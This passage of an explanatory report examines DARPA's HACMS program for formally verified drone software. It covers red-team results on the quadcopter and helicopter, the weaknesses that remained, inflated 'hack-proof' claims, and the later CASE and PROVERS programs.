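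The quadcopter's version of seL4 also gained real-time extensions. Any change to a verified kernel needs new proof, and Klein and colleagues list no proof for these extensions.

In Avionics Magazine's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016), Cofer said that the team would re-engineer the ULB's flight computer for the final test. Boeing re-engineered part of it. It used Ivory for input and output and for the outer control loops, which set targets such as heading and speed, but kept the older code that moves the controls to meet those targets. It also kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof, because the hardware required it. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The helicopter's flight controls therefore depended more on the mission computer's defenses than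 the quadcopter's flight controls did.

Popular accounts often merge the two aircraft. DARPA (2025), for example, describes a single experiment in which the Red Team took over "the systems" at the start of HACMS and tried again at the end. In fact the aircraft ran different software and faced different attacks:

| | SMACCMcopter | Unmanned Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer | seL4 | seL4 |
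| Flight computer | eChronos | VxWorks, unverified |
| Flight-control code | All in Ivory | Partly in Ivory, the rest older code |
| Untrusted software | Linux with camera and Wi-Fi | Separate Linux systems for camera and data logging |
| Who did the work | Galois and the research partners | Mostly Boeing's engineers |
| Attacks in 2017 | Wi-Fi, through the camera software | USB device; malicious camera software |

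*Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) describes a quadcopter demonstration that compared two versions of the SMACCMcopter. In the unprotected version, the attackers entered the camera's Linux system over Wi-Fi, used a memory flaw to reach the encryption keys and replaced them with their own, which let them take over the aircraft from their own ground station. In the protected version, they could still interrupt the camera, but they could not reach the keys or the flight controls. This comparison is fairer than one with the hobbyist original because both versions had encryption and the main difference was the isolation of the camera.

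In February 2017 the ULB flew an autonomous mission around the hills near Mesa while under attack, with a safety pilot on board who never touched the controls. One attack came from a USB device like one a dishonest maintenance worker might plug in. The ULB used its USB port to store flight data, and its camera could guide the aircraft by locking on to a point on the ground. On the unprotected helicopter, a virus spread from the data logger to the camera software and made the camera stow itself, which forced the crew to abort the mission. On the protected one, the logger and the camera had separate partitions, and the virus could not leave the logger.

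The other attack simulated a camera that arrived from its supplier with malware already installed. The malware tried to change the ULB's waypoints and send it into airspace declared off limits for the test, but this attack also failed. Both attacks went beyond the original threat model, which excluded physical access. But they were planned demonstrations of attacks the new design was meant to stop, so they are weaker evidence than the six-week tests, in which the Red Team could look for any weakness.

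The most useful result on the helicopter may be that Boeing's own engineers, including some from its defense business, did the re-engineering with only some help from the researchers. They moved the old software into a virtual machine, split it into partitions and then rewrote the most critical ones, so they did not have to start again. Fisher and colleagues compare this to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes.

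Cofer said at a 2017 briefing that the team had proofs that its systems contained no exploitable vulnerabilities. Klein and colleagues, some of whom worked on the same aircraft, write that the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of system security. Their description is the accurate one, because there were unverified links between the model, the kernel and the finished software. In 2018 Cofer and colleagues claimed only that the Red Team had found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. Draper Laboratory reports that the Red Team did find vulnerabilities in the secured vehicles during the program, and that the defenders fixed many of them but some remained at the end.

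## 2017 to 2026: the Red Team's final report and how the result has been used

The US Air Force cleared the Red Team's final report for public release on September 12, 2017, eight days after DARPA's program managers published their overview of HACMS. In the report's best-known passage, the Red Team, which had spent almost five years attacking the vehicles, says it found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation between partitions in the formally verified components it assessed in the last phase. Galois and the seL4 group had set out to eliminate these flaws. Draper Laboratory writes that the final vehicles resisted most forms of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

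### The flaws that remained

Draper puts the vulnerabilities that remained in the final vehicles down to weak specifications, misused tools and insecure communications.

A specification is weak if software can satisfy it and still do something the designers wanted to prevent. Weak specifications let one of the aircraft violate its geofence. They also left a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its builders had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Draper does not explain the geofence flaw, but the specification might, for example, have required only that every waypoint be inside the permitted area. If the area is L-shaped, a straight flight between two permitted waypoints can cut across the missing corner, so software that meets this specification could still let the aircraft leave the area. Fisher and colleagues' statement that the team proved the helicopter's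 geofencing correct can therefore be true even if the helicopter was the aircraft that violated its geofence.

Non-experts could not always tell which uses of the tools the proofs covered, so they could rely on a guarantee they did not have and build an insecure system. Draper does not say which team this happened to. The problem matters because HACMS hoped to hand its methods to ordinary engineers, and experts were scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide.

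The most serious finding concerns communications. For nearly every critical weakness in the original vehicles' communications, the Red Team found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final vehicles' new communications. Draper fairly does not blame the tools, none of which claimed to provide proven cryptography, and calls the result unsurprising because the program had ruled many aspects of communications security out of scope. But a remote attacker usually has to start with the communications link, so the exclusion left out much of what an owner would want to know about the vehicle's security.

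### What the Red Team found in Galois's code

Besides attacking the vehicles, Draper and Oxford analyzed Galois's code with their own formal tools. They focused on Ivory and Tower, partly because both compile to C, which their tools could already read.

Their most important discovery was a replay attack on an early version of SMACCMPilot's communication code. In a replay attack, the attacker records a valid encrypted message and sends it again later, without needing the key. The receiver will accept a recorded command to land, for example, unless it keeps track of which messages it has already accepted. Ivory could not have prevented this, because accepting a repeated message is not a memory error.

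Analysts found the attack while studying the code to model it. The tools then found it too, both in the analysts' handwritten model and in one extracted automatically from the generated C. This shows that the tools could detect such a flaw once someone had specified what to look for, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

The Red Team also produced a formal proof about a complete Ivory and Tower program, though a tiny one, with two threads that each blink a light. It used CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a mathematical language that describes a program by the sequences of events it can perform. The proof took four steps:

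1. **Model the surroundings.** The analysts described the operating-system call that starts the threads and the two hardware pins that control the lights. The C code switches a pin by writing to a fixed memory address, so they replaced those writes with function calls that they could model.
2. **Write the specification.** Each light goes on, then off, then on again, forever. The events of the two lights may mix in any order.
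3. **Extract the program's behavior.** Draper's tool CspGen translated the generated C into CSP.
4. **Compare them.** Oxford's model checker, FDR, tested whether every sequence of events that the program can perform is one that the specification allows.

Draper reports that the program passed and calls this a proof that it behaves correctly, given the assumptions of the model. But the specification does not cover timing, so lights that blink at the wrong speed would satisfy it. This kind of check rules out only forbidden actions, so it would also pass a program that stops early. The two sides of the assertion that Draper prints are in the opposite order from another example in the same document, which may be a misprint. Read literally, the assertion means that the program can do everything in the specification, not that it can do only that.

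The analysts also used a formal description from Galois to test Tower's rules for running tasks side by side. They found no deadlocks, in which tasks wait for each other forever, and no race conditions, in which the result depends on which task runs first. They checked only cases with the same numbers of threads and variables as some example programs, and left a general proof for later. SMACCMPilot had 30 tasks in 2014, so proving the behavior of the whole autopilot this way would have been a far larger job than the blinking lights.

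### Whether the builders' account fits

Cofer and colleagues maintain that the Red Team found nothing exploitable in the parts of the two aircraft that the defenders had rebuilt. They quote the Red Team's praise and leave out its reservations. Fisher writes that the Red Team could not disrupt the re-engineered vehicles in any test after the baseline.

The builders and the Red Team may both be right. Draper's report also covers the ground vehicles and does not specify which vehicles had which communications flaws. Draper left those details to a companion document, the Final Vehicle Security Assessment Report, which may not be public. The replay attack affected an early version of the code, and Galois may have fixed the flaw before the Red Team's formal assessment. The two sides may also have counted flaws differently. Fisher and colleagues restrict their overview to security problems caused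 by implementation errors, which do not include bad specifications or excluded communications flaws.

This explanation has limits, however. Geofencing was new software on both aircraft, so the geofence violation almost certainly involved a re-engineered part. The builders must have decided that the violation was not an exploitable vulnerability. They also write that by Phase 3 their technology made up the entire SMACCMcopter, so any serious flaw in the quadcopter's communications would have been in re-engineered code too. Their sentence is defensible if it means only that the Red Team found no programming error it could exploit in the new code. The aircraft could still have been vulnerable to remote attackers, and Fisher's broader version is hard to reconcile with the geofence violation.

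DARPA's favorable 2017 overview is not an independent assessment of Galois's work. John Launchbury, who co-wrote it, had also co-written Galois's 2014 paper on Ivory and Tower. Galois's *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award* calls him the company's founder and chief scientist.

### "Hack-proof"

The strongest claims about SMACCMPilot came early. After a demonstration at the Pentagon in May 2014, Galois described its work as "secure, hack-proof critical flight control software". At the time, the autopilot still contained a large C++ library that Ivory could not protect. CBS's *60 Minutes* featured the project in 2015. Trustworthy Systems notes that the segment showed Galois staff hijacking a drone but did not show the new software resisting the same attack.

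In 2021, DARPA took the SMACCMcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to attack it. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* called the software "hack-proof" and "unhackable, even by the pros at DEF CON". Ray Richards of DARPA told the magazine that nobody had succeeded. Gernot Heiser (2021), of the seL4 group, announced that seL4 had "defeated the hackers comprehensively".

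The challenge was much narrower than these descriptions suggest. According to the event's program, Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29*, the quadcopter was running but could not fly. Participants got Wi-Fi access to an isolated virtual machine on its mission computer. They had to break out of it and read or change the encryption keys for the aircraft's telemetry. The venue was open from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. on August 6 and 7, so nobody had more than twelve hours with the aircraft. The Red Team had spent six weeks on a similar problem in 2015.

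DEF CON therefore added a little evidence about seL4's isolation and almost none about Galois's autopilot. The organizers did not ask participants to attack the radio link, where the Red Team had found the most serious weaknesses, or to make the aircraft fly somewhere it should not. Cofer said in his presentation there that if attackers crash the camera's virtual machine, the ground station can restart it remotely while the aircraft keeps flying.

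DARPA's case study cites DEF CON to support its claim that "the system has yet to be successfully hacked". It does not mention the geofence violation or the communications flaws. In April 2025 DARPA published a similar account, stating that HACMS produced machine-checkable proofs that the code was "safe and secure". No such proof covered a whole vehicle.

In December 2023 DARPA gave HACMS its Game Changer award, for the program that looked most influential after ten years. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards accepted it. There is good evidence of that influence. In its last phase, HACMS studied how to use its methods on small ground robots, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. In April 2017, according to McKenna, DARPA gave the Rockwell Collins team a further contract to apply the tools, starting with US Navy programs. Fisher adds that a US defense authorization act directed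 the Department of Defense to study methods developed under HACMS. SMACCMPilot itself, however, never came into wide use, according to *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, a 2025 paper on drone security by Amorim, Taylor and colleagues.

### CASE and PROVERS

DARPA followed HACMS with Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), a program that worked on several of the gaps HACMS had left. Cofer (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, says CASE aimed to make the HACMS approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental". His team at Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, built a set of tools called BriefCASE.

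Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, demonstrate the tools on a surveillance drone. Its mission computer originally had four software components, including an old flight planner that ran on Linux. Analysis tools examined the design and identified the planner and the ground station as the main sources of attack. The engineers then chose from a library of standard defenses, and BriefCASE inserted them into the design:

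- **Filters** discard malformed messages from the radio and malformed flight plans from the planner.
- **A geofence monitor** raises an alert if a flight plan enters a forbidden area or leaves a permitted one.
- **Attestation** makes the ground station measure its own software and send a signed result. The aircraft accepts messages only from stations that pass.
- **Virtualization** puts the old planner in a Linux virtual machine on seL4.

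Attestation partly solves a problem that the HACMS team had considered unsolved, in which an attacker takes over an authorized operator's identity. It can detect a ground station whose software somebody has altered, but not a dishonest operator at an unaltered station.

HAMR, the CASE replacement for Trusted Build, generates the code that connects components, along with evidence that every connection in the model has a matching path in the code and that the code has no additional paths. The second property matters more for security, because an extra path could let a hostile component reach the flight controls. For filters and monitors, another tool generates code from the component's contract, proves that the code matches the contract, and passes it to a verified compiler. Ivory had no verified compiler.

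The final CASE demonstration, in December 2021, added wireless tablets to an existing military avionics system. The attacks in it included malicious code and spoofed aircraft. Engineers are less likely to misuse better tools, but someone still has to write the contracts and draw the geofence correctly.

In PROVERS, a later DARPA program, the INSPECTA team ran a company's existing software for groups of drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included real hardware. This resembles Boeing's first step on the Little Bird in HACMS. The test shows that seL4 can host the software, and the team describes it as a basis for further verification.

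### Harmful commands in the correct format

Amorim and colleagues criticize HACMS for a different gap. Its software checked that a command was authentic and correctly formatted, but not whether carrying it out would be dangerous. They call attacks that use valid commands to cause harm "stealthy", and describe three on today's common open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4:

- An attacker opens the parachute while the aircraft is climbing. ArduPilot's documentation lists conditions for opening it, but the software does not enforce them.
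- An attacker sets several PX4 tuning parameters to values that are each within the allowed range but dangerous together. With two other parameters set high, a pitch rate of 221 degrees per second made the aircraft crash. The default limit is 220, but the operator can raise it to 1,800.
- An attacker uploads more waypoints than announced. The leftovers stay in memory and can redirect a later flight.

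Their remedy combines seL4 with a monitor called DATUM, which checks each command against rules about its values, its timing and the state of the aircraft. seL4 isolates the network software from the flight software, so an attacker who takes over the network software cannot bypass the monitor. The monitor detected all three attacks. Average message delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds for ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds for PX4, and memory use rose by about 46 megabytes for each.

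These tests ran only in simulation, and the authors both chose the attacks and wrote the rules for detecting them. They did not attack SMACCMPilot, but its operators could also change tuning parameters by radio, so the same kind of attack might well have worked on it.

Amorim and colleagues go too far when they write that the HACMS model assumes only malformed messages can cause harm. The HACMS team knew that valid commands could destroy the aircraft and deliberately allowed them. A strict monitor protects against stolen credentials and clumsy operators, but it also takes away options that could save the aircraft in an emergency. Amorim and colleagues recognize this and let engineers adjust the rules, because a skilled pilot might open the parachute against the rules to slow down and avoid a head-on collision. The monitor is probably worth it for a hobbyist's or a delivery company's drone,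 but the choice is less clear for a military aircraft.

### Cheaper proofs and stronger attackers

HACMS left much unproved because proofs were expensive. In 2021 Richards told Air Force Magazine that formal methods had reached a "tipping point" and that companies were using them at scale where they saw a benefit. The magazine mentions verified components in Google's and Firefox's web browsers and in Amazon's cloud services. If proofs keep getting cheaper, an autopilot like SMACCMPilot could have some of the narrower guarantees it lacked, such as a proof that its run-time checks never fail. Cheaper proofs would not have prevented the geofence violation, because the mistake was in the specification.

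The HACMS attack tests become less informative as attackers improve, because one team's failed attempt in 2015 is little evidence of what later attackers with better tools can do. The seL4 proof does not weaken in this way because, where its assumptions hold, it applies to every possible attack on the kernel, however capable the attacker.
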